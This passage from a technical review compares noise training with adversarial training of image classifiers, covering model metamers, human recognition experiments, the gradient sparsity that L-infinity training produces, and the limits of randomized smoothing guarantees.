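By the chain rule, each step changes the image by a weighted mixture of the input gradients of the units in the chosen layer, and the weights depend on how far each unit still is from its target. In layers that end in a ReLU, the procedure treats the ReLU's slope as 1 everywhere, because the true gradient is zero for inactive units. The final layer's units are the 1,000 logits, so generating a metamer of that layer means following a mixture of logit gradients for thousands of steps, which is similar to the procedure Kaur and colleagues used to draw a target class.

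In the two-feature problem, we can make a metamer of the image x = (1, 0.1) by starting from (0, 0) and changing the image until a linear classifier w gives the same output as it does for x. Every step runs along w, so the metamer is (w·x/‖w‖²)w. With the ordinary weights (1, 10), it is (0.02, 0.20), so the large feature has almost disappeared and the faint one has twice its original strength. With the weights from noise training at σ = 0.5, it is (0.85, 0.41), which restores most of the large feature. Training against an L2 attack of matching size gives the same weights and so the same metamer. The linear problem predicts that both methods should improve metamers if their strengths match.

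In early layers, though, a metamer can be recognisable without any alignment. The first layer of ResNet-50 has about 800,000 activations and the image has only 150,528 pixel values, so matching the activations determines most of the image, whatever the individual gradients look like. The metamer depends heavily on the gradients only in late layers, where a few thousand numbers or fewer represent the whole image. Late-layer metamers are therefore the relevant evidence about alignment.

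Recognisable metamers show that a network is sensitive to the things people rely on, whereas robustness means that it is insensitive to changes people ignore. Feather and colleagues point out that a network can have either property without the other.

### The networks and the recognition task

The main comparison used two ImageNet architectures, ResNet-50 and the older, shallower AlexNet. Feather and colleagues took the adversarially trained ResNet-50s from a public library and trained the adversarial AlexNets and all the control networks themselves. The attacks had size 3 in L2 and 8/255 in L-infinity, and another ResNet-50 was trained against L-infinity attacks of size 4/255. In their own adversarial training, they computed each attack in seven gradient steps.

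Feather and colleagues trained the control models with a new random perturbation of each image on every pass through the data. For the L2 control, they drew a random sample on the L2 ball of size 3. For the L-infinity control, they randomly added or subtracted 8/255 at each pixel value. They then clipped the perturbed images to the valid range from 0 to 1. Earlier work had found that random perturbations do little to prevent adversarial attacks, so the controls were meant to separate the effect of the attack's direction from the effect of perturbing the images at all.

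The metamers came from 400 photographs, 25 in each of 16 everyday categories such as dog, truck and clock. Online participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 300 milliseconds, and then clicked on one of 16 icons, so guessing gives 6.25% correct. Each architecture had its own group of 20 participants. Each person saw only one version of a photograph, either the original or a metamer from one layer of one network, so that they would not remember it from another version. This leaves about nine images per person for each combination of network and layer.

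### What people recognised

People easily recognised metamers of the first layers of ordinary networks, but recognition fell from layer to layer and was close to chance by the last layer. Feather and colleagues found this decline in all ten ordinary networks they tested, including large ones trained on far more images than ImageNet contains. Many of the late-layer metamers looked like static.

Adversarial training made metamers from the deep layers of both architectures easier to recognise, for every type and size of attack. These metamers were still harder to recognise than photographs, even though participants chose from 16 icons and could guess correctly from a badly distorted picture.

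The table compares how well people recognized metamers from pairs of networks, averaged over layers. The F statistic compares the difference between the two networks with how much that difference varies from person to person. F would usually be around 1 if there were no real difference.

| Comparison | ResNet-50 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| L2 attacks against ordinary training | 792 | 519 |
| L2 attacks against random L2 perturbations | 242 | 623 |
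| L-infinity attacks (8/255) against ordinary training | 315 | 105 |
| L-infinity attacks (8/255) against random ±8/255 | 176 | 121 |
| L-infinity attacks (4/255) against ordinary training | 403 | – |

All of these differences favour adversarial training over training with random perturbations, each with a p-value below 0.0001. After accounting for differences between people, the type of training explains 85 to 98% of the remaining variation.

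None of these tests compares random perturbations with ordinary training, so they do not show that random perturbations had no effect at all. A separate experiment with 40 participants gives a better idea of how small the effect was. People recognised final-layer metamers from the AlexNet with random L2 perturbations no better than chance, and they did not agree on which of these images were easier. Metamers from its third layer were about as recognisable as final-layer metamers from the adversarially trained AlexNet. (The description of this experiment gives the perturbation size as 1, although the rest of the paper gives 3, so one of the two numbers is presumably a slip.)

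Feather and colleagues also tested whether smoothness alone could explain the benefit. They made metamers from the ordinary AlexNet again, this time penalising differences between neighbouring pixels and keeping pixel values in a reasonable range. The metamers became easier to recognise, but those from the adversarially trained network were still clearly better. This agrees with the earlier argument that filtering high frequencies out of a gradient does not put the object's parts in the right places.

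*On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021) reports that smoothness regularisation is enough to produce adversarial examples that people can recognise as the target class. If so, the iterated form of alignment does not require training on attacks. However, adversarial examples are in one respect an easier test than metamers, because they usually start from a photograph rather than static.

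### How weak the random perturbations were

The L2 control and the L2 attack both had length 3, but a random perturbation spreads that length over all 150,528 pixel values. As in the earlier rule that matches σ to ε by length, the standard deviation per value is 3 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0077. The weakest noise in Kaur and colleagues' image-drawing experiments was 0.25, about 32 times as strong. (It makes no difference whether the samples came from the surface of the ball or evenly from its whole volume, because in so many dimensions nearly all of the volume is next to the surface.)

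The random L-infinity perturbation has a standard deviation of 8/255 (about 0.031), which gives it an L2 length of about 12. It is four times as large as the L2 control but an eighth as large as Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25.

Changing one pixel by 0.1 in all three colours gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.17. The table compares this length with the noise along the same direction at each noise level. It also compares the size of the leading penalty from the small-noise expansion, which grows with σ². The values in the last two columns are calculated from the noise level, not measured.

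| Training perturbation | Noise per pixel value | One-pixel change, in standard deviations of the noise | Leading penalty, relative to the L2 control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, L2 length 3 | 0.0077 | 22 | 1 |
| Random ±8/255 | 0.031 | 5.5 | 16 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.7 | about 1,000 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | about 4,200 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.17 | about 16,700 |

With the L2 control, a network can still detect a faint change in one pixel with almost perfect reliability, so training does not push it to stop using such details. Noise at 0.25 hides the same change. An L2 attack of size 3 can erase a square pattern up to 17 pixels wide with a contrast of 0.1. Under the equal-shift rule, this attack matches noise of about 1.3, 170 times the level in the control.

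The networks' accuracy on unmodified ImageNet images also suggests that the random perturbations changed little.

| Training | ResNet-50 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 56.5% |
| Random, L2 length 3 | 76.6% | 58.0% |
| Random ±8/255 | 73.1% | 57.7% |
| L2 attacks, ε = 3 | 57.9% | 41.9% |
| L-infinity attacks, ε = 4/255 | 62.4% | – |
| L-infinity attacks, ε = 8/255 | 47.9% | 29.7% |

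Robust training normally reduces accuracy, as it did for all five adversarially trained networks. The L2 controls were slightly more accurate than the ordinary networks. Differences of a point or two mean little because the ordinary networks were ready-made and may have had different training settings, but the ResNet-50 trained against the L2 attack was 18 points less accurate than the ordinary one. Feather and colleagues also attacked all the networks and found that those trained with random perturbations were typically about as vulnerable as ordinary ones.

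### A different mechanism, or the same one at lower strength

One interpretation of the experiment is that recognisable metamers require a search for harmful directions during training. An attack finds patterns that the network currently depends on but people don't notice, and training then removes that dependence. Random perturbations almost never contain such a pattern at a useful strength. If this is the whole explanation, noise training and adversarial training improve gradients for different reasons, and more noise would not close the gap.

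The other interpretation is that both methods make the network stop using details that the perturbation can hide, but the control was too weak to hide anything important. This happens in the linear problem, where noise at σ = 0.0077 changes the best weights only from (1, 10) to (1, 9.94) and barely changes the metamer.

The L-infinity control is weak evidence that the search matters. It was four times as strong as the L2 control and lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by three points, so it did affect training, yet its metamers were much less recognisable than those from the matching attack. But the L2 control's penalty was negligible, so one 16 times larger may still be too small, and noise at 0.25 gives a penalty 60 times larger again.

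Experiments with sound gave the same pattern as the image experiments. Feather and colleagues trained two networks to recognise a word in a two-second recording, then trained them again with attacks or random perturbations. Attacks on the sound wave improved the metamers in four of five cases, and random perturbations of equal size always did worse than the attacks. The random perturbations were very weak here too, since a length of 1 spread over 40,000 samples made them 26 decibels quieter than the recording. Nearly all the training recordings contained background sounds, and even the quietest of these had about six times the amplitude of the random perturbation.

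Even ordinary training exposed the sound networks to this random background sound, which was often louder than the speech, and people still found the networks' late-layer metamers unrecognisable. Strong interference is therefore not always enough to make metamers recognisable. Gaussian noise might still work, since it covers every direction equally, whereas recordings of traffic or music occupy a small part of the space of possible sounds, and an attacker can use the rest.

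Another image network, VOneAlexNet, comes closer to noise training. It begins with fixed filters that imitate the primary visual cortex, and its training adds Gaussian noise to their outputs. Feather and colleagues compared it with LowpassAlexNet, which has no added noise but blurs its activations before reducing their resolution. The two networks had nearly the same accuracy on clean images and were about equally robust to attacks, and both were more robust than an ordinary AlexNet. But LowpassAlexNet had much more recognisable metamers, mainly in the intermediate layers. So noise strong enough to improve robustness did not improve metamers as much as a change to the architecture did. However, the fixed filters could be responsible for this, and noise inside a network is not the same as noise on the pixels.

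The simplest version of the strength interpretation, that metamers improve whenever robustness does, also fails within adversarial training. Across 26 image networks, robustness and final-layer recognition had a correlation of 0.73, but most of this came from the gap between networks trained on attacks and those that weren't. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues concluded that something about the adversarial training procedure other than robustness itself improves metamers. Kaur and colleagues similarly saw little change in their pictures when SmoothAdv made a noise-trained network more robust.

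The equal-size control rules out the idea that any perturbation of length 3 is enough, but it provides very little evidence about noise training as Cohen, Kaur and their colleagues practised it. Given the arithmetic and the unchanged accuracy, the weakness of the noise is enough to explain why the L2 control failed. Stronger noise might succeed, but the sound networks and VOneAlexNet give some reason for doubt.

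### Degradation that does not search for a weakness

Blurring is a useful comparison because it removes a lot of detail but does not depend on the network. *Training convolutional neural networks with blurry images* (Jeon, Parde and Tong, 2025), a conference abstract, compared networks trained partly on blurred images with networks trained only on clear ones. People and other networks recognised metamers made from the last convolutional layer more accurately when the metamers came from the blur-trained networks, and the benefit was larger for greyscale images than for colour.

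This result weakens the claim that only a search for harmful directions can improve metamers. Blur removes fine details that noise at high σ would also hide, so the result fits the idea that the random control was too weak. But the abstract gives no numbers and does not mention an adversarially trained network, so blur training may give only a small part of the benefit of adversarial training. Blur also leaves low-frequency patterns intact, while strong noise hides faint patterns at every frequency.

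Metamers can improve without any degradation in training. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, made each metamer from several networks, switching to a different one every ten steps. Late-layer metamers from a single ordinary network were unrecognisable, but metamers from a group of four ordinary convolutional networks were recognisable. Those from groups of adversarially trained networks also looked clear and natural.

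The likely reason is that each network discards information in its own way. Feather and colleagues had found that people and other networks usually fail to recognise a network's late-layer metamers, and that adversarial training makes them easier for both to recognise. Switching between networks cancels the peculiarities of each one, much as averaging a gradient over noisy copies of the input cancels its fluctuations. Recognisable metamers can therefore have more than one cause, so two training methods that both produce them may do so in different ways.

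### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The direct test is to repeat the metamer experiment with random perturbations at σ = 0.008, 0.03, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, keeping the architecture, training schedule and recognition task the same. If the control failed because it was too weak, recognition of late-layer metamers should rise with σ and approach the level of the adversarially trained network. If the search for harmful directions is essential, recognition should stay near chance even when the noise lowers accuracy as much as the attacks do. If recognition rose but stopped well short of the adversarial level, that would mean noise provides only part of the benefit.

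The ResNet-50 networks that Cohen and colleagues trained at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 would be a natural starting point. At σ = 0.5, their smoothed classifier was right on 57% of ImageNet images, close to the 57.9% for the ResNet-50 trained on L2 attacks. Matching the networks by clean accuracy would avoid choosing a conversion between σ and ε.

A negative result with those networks would be hard to interpret, because overfitting to one noise level could have caused it. Training a second set of networks with a random noise level for each image would guard against this. The procedure could also match activations averaged over noisy copies of both images, but that would introduce the same problem as in Kaur and colleagues' work, where averaging at test time makes it hard to attribute the pictures to training.

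People need not judge every condition. Feather and colleagues found that how well people recognized a metamer correlated strongly with how well other networks recognized it, and suggested using networks to screen for poor metamers. Lukas and colleagues scored their images this way. None of their main groups of networks was trained with noise, but their method could compare noise levels without participants before a smaller study with people.

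The opposite test would weaken the attacks instead of strengthening the noise. Under the equal-shift rule, the L2 control corresponds to an attack of size 2.33 × 0.0077 ≈ 0.018. If adversarial training at that size also left late-layer metamers unrecognisable, the control's low strength would be enough to explain its failure. If it made them clearly more recognisable, the direction of the perturbation would matter even at equal shift.

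## How the norm and size of the attack change the gradients

In Feather and colleagues' experiment, networks trained against L-infinity attacks had more recognisable metamers than ordinary networks, as did networks trained against L2 attacks. This result is hard to reconcile with the explanation that a penalty on the gradient's L2 length produces aligned gradients. Noise and L2 attacks both lead to such a penalty, but an L-infinity attack penalises the sum of the absolute gradient values, and in the linear problem it removed a feature that noise never removes entirely. If L-infinity training also aligns gradients, an L2 penalty cannot be the whole cause.

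### Networks trained in each norm

Tsipras and colleagues trained separate networks against L2 and L-infinity attacks on three datasets. The last column of the table gives ε√d, the L2 length of an L-infinity attack that changes every pixel value by the full ε.

| Dataset | L2 attack size | L-infinity attack size | Largest L2 length of the L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
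| CIFAR-10 | 0.314 | 4/255 | 0.87 |
| Reduced ImageNet | 1 | 0.005 | 1.9 |

The L-infinity attacks could move an image further than the L2 attacks, but on CIFAR-10, training against them reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly more. An ordinary network classified 92.2% of clean images correctly, the L2-trained network 88.4% and the L-infinity-trained network 86.5%.

Tsipras and colleagues describe the gradients of adversarially trained networks as aligned without distinguishing between L2 and L-infinity training. They made pictures of another class by following the loss gradient in networks of both kinds, so L-infinity training seems to align both the single gradient and the gradient followed over many steps. However, they judged the pictures by eye, so it is hard to tell whether the two norms affect the gradient differently.

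One experiment trained linear classifiers, whose gradients are their weights, to separate handwritten 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier used pixels that had almost no correlation with the label. After training against L-infinity attacks of size ε = 0.2, the classifier gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by ε. An ordinary classifier trained on only a few of the best-correlated pixels was even more robust than the adversarially trained one, so choosing the right pixels was enough for robustness on this problem.

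### Why L-infinity training makes gradients sparse

A vector is sparse when a few entries account for most of its total size. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, worked out why L-infinity attacks favour sparse weights in a single-layer classifier. Its loss is g(−y w·x), where g is a convex function that never decreases, such as the logistic loss. The worst attack changes this to

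g(ε‖w‖₁ − y w·x).

With a learning rate of one, a training step then changes the weight of pixel i by

g′ · (y xᵢ − ε sign(wᵢ)),

where g′ is the slope of g for that image. The term y xᵢ pushes the weight in the direction in which the pixel predicts the label, and its average measures the pixel's strength as a feature. The other term pulls the weight towards zero. Chalasani and colleagues proved that if a group of features is independent of the rest given the label, and its average strength is below ε, then its weights shrink on average.

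In the same calculation, an L2 attack replaces ε‖w‖₁ with ε‖w‖₂, so the pull becomes εwᵢ/‖w‖₂. For a pixel whose weight is 1% of ‖w‖₂, this is a hundredth of the L-infinity pull. The L2 pull weakens as the weight shrinks, as does the pull from weak noise, which is also proportional to the weight. Of the three, only the L-infinity attack pulls at full strength until the weight reaches zero.

Chalasani and colleagues then tested whether deep networks behave similarly. They measured attributions, which divide a classifier's output among the pixels, instead of raw gradients. Their main method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image u, often a black one, and averages the gradient along the straight line from u to x:

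IGᵢ = (xᵢ − uᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢF(u + a(x − u)) da.

For a single-layer classifier, this works out as each pixel's share of w·(x − u), so sparse weights give sparse attributions.

They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. With the d absolute values sorted from smallest to largest, v₁ to v_d, it is

G = 1 − 2 Σₖ (vₖ/‖v‖₁) (d − k + ½)/d.

The index is 0 when all the values are equal and close to 1 when only one of many is nonzero. Gaussian noise scores about 0.41. The table compares the gain in the index from L-infinity adversarial training with the gain from adding an L1 penalty on the weights to ordinary training. The classifiers for Mushroom and Spambase, which are tabular datasets, have a single layer.

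| Dataset | L-infinity attack size | Gini gain, attacks | Accuracy lost, attacks | Gini gain, weight penalty | Accuracy lost, weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom | 0.1 | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

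(The size for CIFAR-10 must refer to the 0-to-255 scale, since on a scale from 0 to 1 it would let an attacker replace the whole image.)

For the single-layer classifiers, the weight penalty worked almost as well as the attacks. It worked much less well for the image networks, presumably because a network's input gradient depends on products of weights from many layers. L-infinity training acts directly on the gradient, so it can make the gradient sparse without making the weights sparse.

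Integrated Gradients also multiplies by xᵢ − uᵢ, so with a black baseline every black pixel gets zero attribution regardless of its gradient. Chalasani and colleagues allowed for this by reporting gains over an ordinary network. But their comparisons did not include L2 attacks or noise, so the results do not show that the sparsity comes from the norm.

### Length and spread

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) compares L-infinity attacks with L2 attacks. It measures input gradients directly, in 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds and in ready-made 50-layer networks on ImageNet. As the L-infinity attack size increased, the sum of the absolute gradient values fell and the gradients became sparser. Even attacks small enough to leave accuracy about the same as with ordinary training had a clear effect.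 Neither L2 attacks nor stronger weight decay made the gradients sparser.

One of their measures, the share of gradient values below a fixed threshold, is hard to interpret because halving a gradient raises the share without changing the picture. The comparison with L2 attacks used Hoyer sparsity, which does not depend on the gradient's length:

H(g) = (√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1).

It is 0 when all values have the same size and 1 when only one is not zero.

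The ratio in this formula also links the two penalties, since

‖g‖₁ = ‖g‖₂ × (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂).

For a CIFAR-10 image, the ratio of the gradient's L1 norm to its L2 norm lies between 1, when the gradient is concentrated in a single pixel value, and 55, when it is spread evenly over all of them. For Gaussian static, the ratio is about 44. Noise training, L2 adversarial training and L-infinity adversarial training all favor short gradients. L-infinity training also favors sparse ones, because concentrating a gradient of a given length in fewer pixels lowers its penalty.

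Lunk and colleagues did not test noise training, but the exact solutions for two features suggest it would behave like L2 training. Noise of σ = 0.5, or the matching L2 attack, lowers the Gini index of the weights from 0.41 to 0.18, while an L-infinity attack of size 0.1 raises it to 0.5, the maximum for two features.

Their theorem concerns two-layer ReLU networks trained on a close variant of the adversarial loss, with weight decay. Suppose that the amount of data and the width of the network grow while ε and the weight decay shrink at suitable rates. The trained networks then approach a classifier f that has the lowest possible expected loss and, among all such classifiers, minimises

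E‖∇f(x)‖* + α[f].

Here ‖·‖* is again the dual of the attack's norm, [f] is the smallest weight-decay penalty needed to build f from a two-layer network, and α is the limiting ratio of weight decay to attack size. The attack's norm affects the choice only among functions that the data leave equally good. In a two-dimensional example, the data left the best boundary undetermined in a central region. The ordinary network drew a wildly oscillating boundary there, while the adversarially trained one drew a boundary with stretches parallel to the axes, where the gradient has only one non-zero entry.

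The theorem explains less about photographs than this example suggests, because ties are rare in the limit it describes. It assumes that images of some class can occur everywhere in the input space. Under the cross-entropy loss, the best classifier must then output the true log-odds at every image, so the norm has no effect on it. Under the absolute-error loss that Lunk and colleagues start from, ties occur only where the two classes are equally likely. The sparsity in real networks must therefore come from something the limit removes, such as attacks of a definite size or the large gaps between a finite number of training images.

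A gradient can be sparse without being aligned. For example, a gradient concentrated in ten random pixels would show nothing recognisable. Sparser gradients may look more aligned because the blank background makes the object stand out. This could bias judgements by eye towards L-infinity-trained networks, so comparisons between norms need a measure such as Srinivas and colleagues' similarity to the score.

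### How small an attack is enough

If shortening the gradient is what matters, training against even small attacks should have some effect. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 against L-infinity attacks of four sizes, up to the usual 8/255. The table shows the percentage of images each network classified correctly. The attacks in the last two columns used ten steps.

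| Training attack size | Clean | Attack of 4/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 0.01% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 91.0% | 34.3% | 4.5% |
| 2/255 | 90.9% | 50.8% | 14.4% |
| 4/255 | 89.8% | 61.3% | 27.3% |
| 8/255 | 87.3% | 74.0% | 47.4% |

Aggarwal and colleagues judged by eye that the gradients aligned with the image at every attack size used in training, including 1/255. They then attacked the images with a limit of 32/255. Attacks on the adversarially trained networks often turned a cat into a dog, a frog into a deer or a truck into a car, while attacks on the ordinary network only made the images noisier.

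So a network can have aligned gradients and lose no clean accuracy, but fail on 95% of images under the standard attack. Alignment evidently doesn't require enough robustness to score well on benchmarks. It may still require some, since the network trained at 1/255 was far more robust than the ordinary one.

An attack of 1/255 is also stronger than it sounds, because it can change all 3,072 values. If the gradient is spread across those values like random noise, the attack shifts the image towards the decision boundary by 44/255, or 0.17. Under the equal-shift rule, that matches Gaussian noise of about 0.07, nearly ten times the noise level in Feather and colleagues' L2 control, although their images were larger.

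Aggarwal and colleagues used 50-layer networks to find birds in photographs without training them on the birds' positions. They drew a box around the brightest part of a heatmap and counted it as correct if the area it shared with the true box was more than half of the area the two covered together. The ordinary network was correct for 60.4% of the images, and networks trained with attack sizes of 0.5, 1 and 2 (the paper doesn't name the norm) were correct for 77.9%, 74.6% and 69.9%. The benefit shrank as the attack grew and classification accuracy fell from 78.7% to 70.0%. This resembles the excessive robustness that Srinivas and colleagues described, although a good heatmap is only indirect evidence of an aligned gradient.

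The same paper includes networks trained with Gaussian noise, but only in tests of how well networks transfer to a new dataset. In one test, networks trained on photographed house numbers classified MNIST digits. The ordinary network got 54.0% right, those trained on attacks of up to 4/255 got 76 to 77%, and those trained with the three lowest noise levels got 72 to 75%. At the highest strength, the noise-trained network got 58.2% and the attack-trained network got 69.3%. When the networks learned from MNIST and classified another set of handwritten digits, the network trained with the most noise got 81.2% and the one trained on the strongest attack got 74.0%. Both methods clearly helped, and neither was consistently better. Aggarwal and colleagues didn't show the gradients of the noise-trained networks.

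Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, trained 50-layer ImageNet networks against L2 attacks of size 1, 3 and 10. They used each network's gradients to alter photographs by an L2 distance of at most 30, which is about 0.08 per pixel value if spread evenly over the image. Online participants saw each altered picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine categories.

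Image changes of length 30, guided by the network trained at size 3, made people stop reporting the original category about 90% of the time. When the changes targeted a particular new category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Changes guided by the ordinary network had almost no effect. Blending in a photograph of the target category, with the same limit on the change, did not work either.

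The network trained at size 1 matched human judgements less well than the one trained at size 3. Training at size 10 did not clearly improve the match, and the changes it produced disrupted people's judgements less at the same length. The networks trained at sizes 3 and 10 worked best for steering people towards a chosen category.

These results suggest that training against a weak attack is enough to make a gradient look right in a single picture, but that changing what people see with a small change to the image needs training against a stronger attack. Strengthening the attack seems to help only up to a point. The comparison is loose because Aggarwal and colleagues used small images, L-infinity attacks and their own judgement, while Gaziv and colleagues used neither L-infinity attacks nor noise. Repeating Gaziv and colleagues' experiment on the ImageNet networks that Cohen and colleagues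 trained on noise would measure both training methods by people's answers.

### Why Gaussian smoothing guarantees little in L-infinity

The difference between the norms is largest in the guarantees for smoothed classifiers. For inputs with d dimensions, an L-infinity attack of size ε can have an L2 length of ε√d, so Cohen and colleagues' guarantee for L2 attacks up to radius R covers L-infinity attacks only up to R/√d.

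The table extends the earlier example (σ = 0.5, R = 1.16) to other image sizes. The last column gives the σ that would guarantee robustness to 8/255 if the network could still give 99% of the noisy copies the same label.

| Image | Pixel values d | √d | Guaranteed L-infinity size | σ needed for 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28 | 784 | 28 | 10.6/255 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 colour | 3,072 | 55 | 5.3/255 | 0.75 |
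| 64 × 64 colour | 12,288 | 111 | 2.7/255 | 1.5 |
| 224 × 224 colour | 150,528 | 388 | 0.76/255 | 5.2 |

Noise of 5.2 is five times the range from black to white, so we shouldn't expect any classifier to label 99% of such images consistently.

A better choice of noise would not help much. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered a classifier that looks only at the sum of all pixel values:

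1. Independent noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel gives the sum a standard deviation of σ√d.
2. An attack that raises every pixel by ε raises the sum by εd.
3. Measured in standard deviations of the noise, the attack moves the sum by ε√d/σ, which grows with the size of the image.

Over many pixels, the sum of almost any independent noise is close to Gaussian, so changing the noise distribution gains little. For a classifier that is 99% consistent, no such noise can guarantee robustness to L-infinity attacks larger than 7.1σ/√d, about three times the 2.3σ/√d that Gaussian noise achieves. Uniform noise does much worse because its guarantee shrinks as 1/d rather than 1/√d.

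Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, extended the result to noise that is not independent across pixels. Any noise that guarantees robustness to L-infinity attacks of a fixed size for every possible network must have variance proportional to d in at least 99% of the pixels. They concluded that dividing the Gaussian L2 radius by √d gives almost the best L-infinity guarantee that smoothing can provide.

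However, classifiers can tolerate more noise on larger images. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) cites Cohen and colleagues' argument that σ, and therefore the L2 radius, can increase with resolution. If an image has twice as many pixels in each direction, averaging blocks of four halves the noise, so a classifier can handle twice the σ. The L2 radius and √d then both double, so the guaranteed L-infinity size stays the same.

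The limit also appears in the gradient, because Gaussian averaging bounds the gradient's L2 length but not how it is spread across pixels. At σ = 0.5, the gradient of a smoothed class probability has an L2 length of at most 0.8. On a 224 × 224 color image, its absolute values could still add up to 0.8 × √(224 × 224 × 3), or about 310. A change of one step on the 0-to-255 scale in every pixel could then shift the probability by up to 310/255 under this bound, which is more than 1, so the bound does not limit the shift.

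None of this shows that noise-trained networks are weak against L-infinity attacks. The guarantees have to hold for every network that makes the same predictions on noisy copies of an input, including one that responds only to overall brightness. A network with a sparse gradient would withstand far larger L-infinity attacks than its guarantee covers.

### What an L2 penalty can still explain

L-infinity training aligns gradients and favours sparse ones, a preference that Gaussian noise cannot reproduce. Alignment therefore does not require a penalty on the gradient's L2 length. It may still require a short gradient, because L-infinity training also reduces the L2 length. Ganz and colleagues' L-infinity-trained network was almost as accurate under L2 attacks as their L2-trained one. The explanation that alignment depends on a short gradient, however training shortens it, fits both norms.

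Sparsity cannot be the common cause, since L2 training aligns gradients without making them sparser. Each method penalizes sensitivity, so a network keeps only the sensitivity that lowers its classification loss enough to outweigh the penalty, and the norm determines how the remaining sensitivity is spread over the pixels. This explanation is broader than an L2 penalty but vaguer, and it doesn't by itself predict that the remaining patterns will look meaningful to people.

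The shared-geometry claim is more vulnerable to the L-infinity results. In the linear problem with images on a slanted line, only L-infinity training gave a gradient that pointed partly off the line. Srinivas and colleagues used only L2 attacks when they compared training methods on CIFAR-10, so their results do not show whether L-infinity-trained networks are also less sensitive off the manifold than along it. If the gradients of L-infinity-trained networks looked aligned but pointed further off the manifold than those of noise-trained networks with the same accuracy, lying along the manifold could not be what makes a gradient recognisable.
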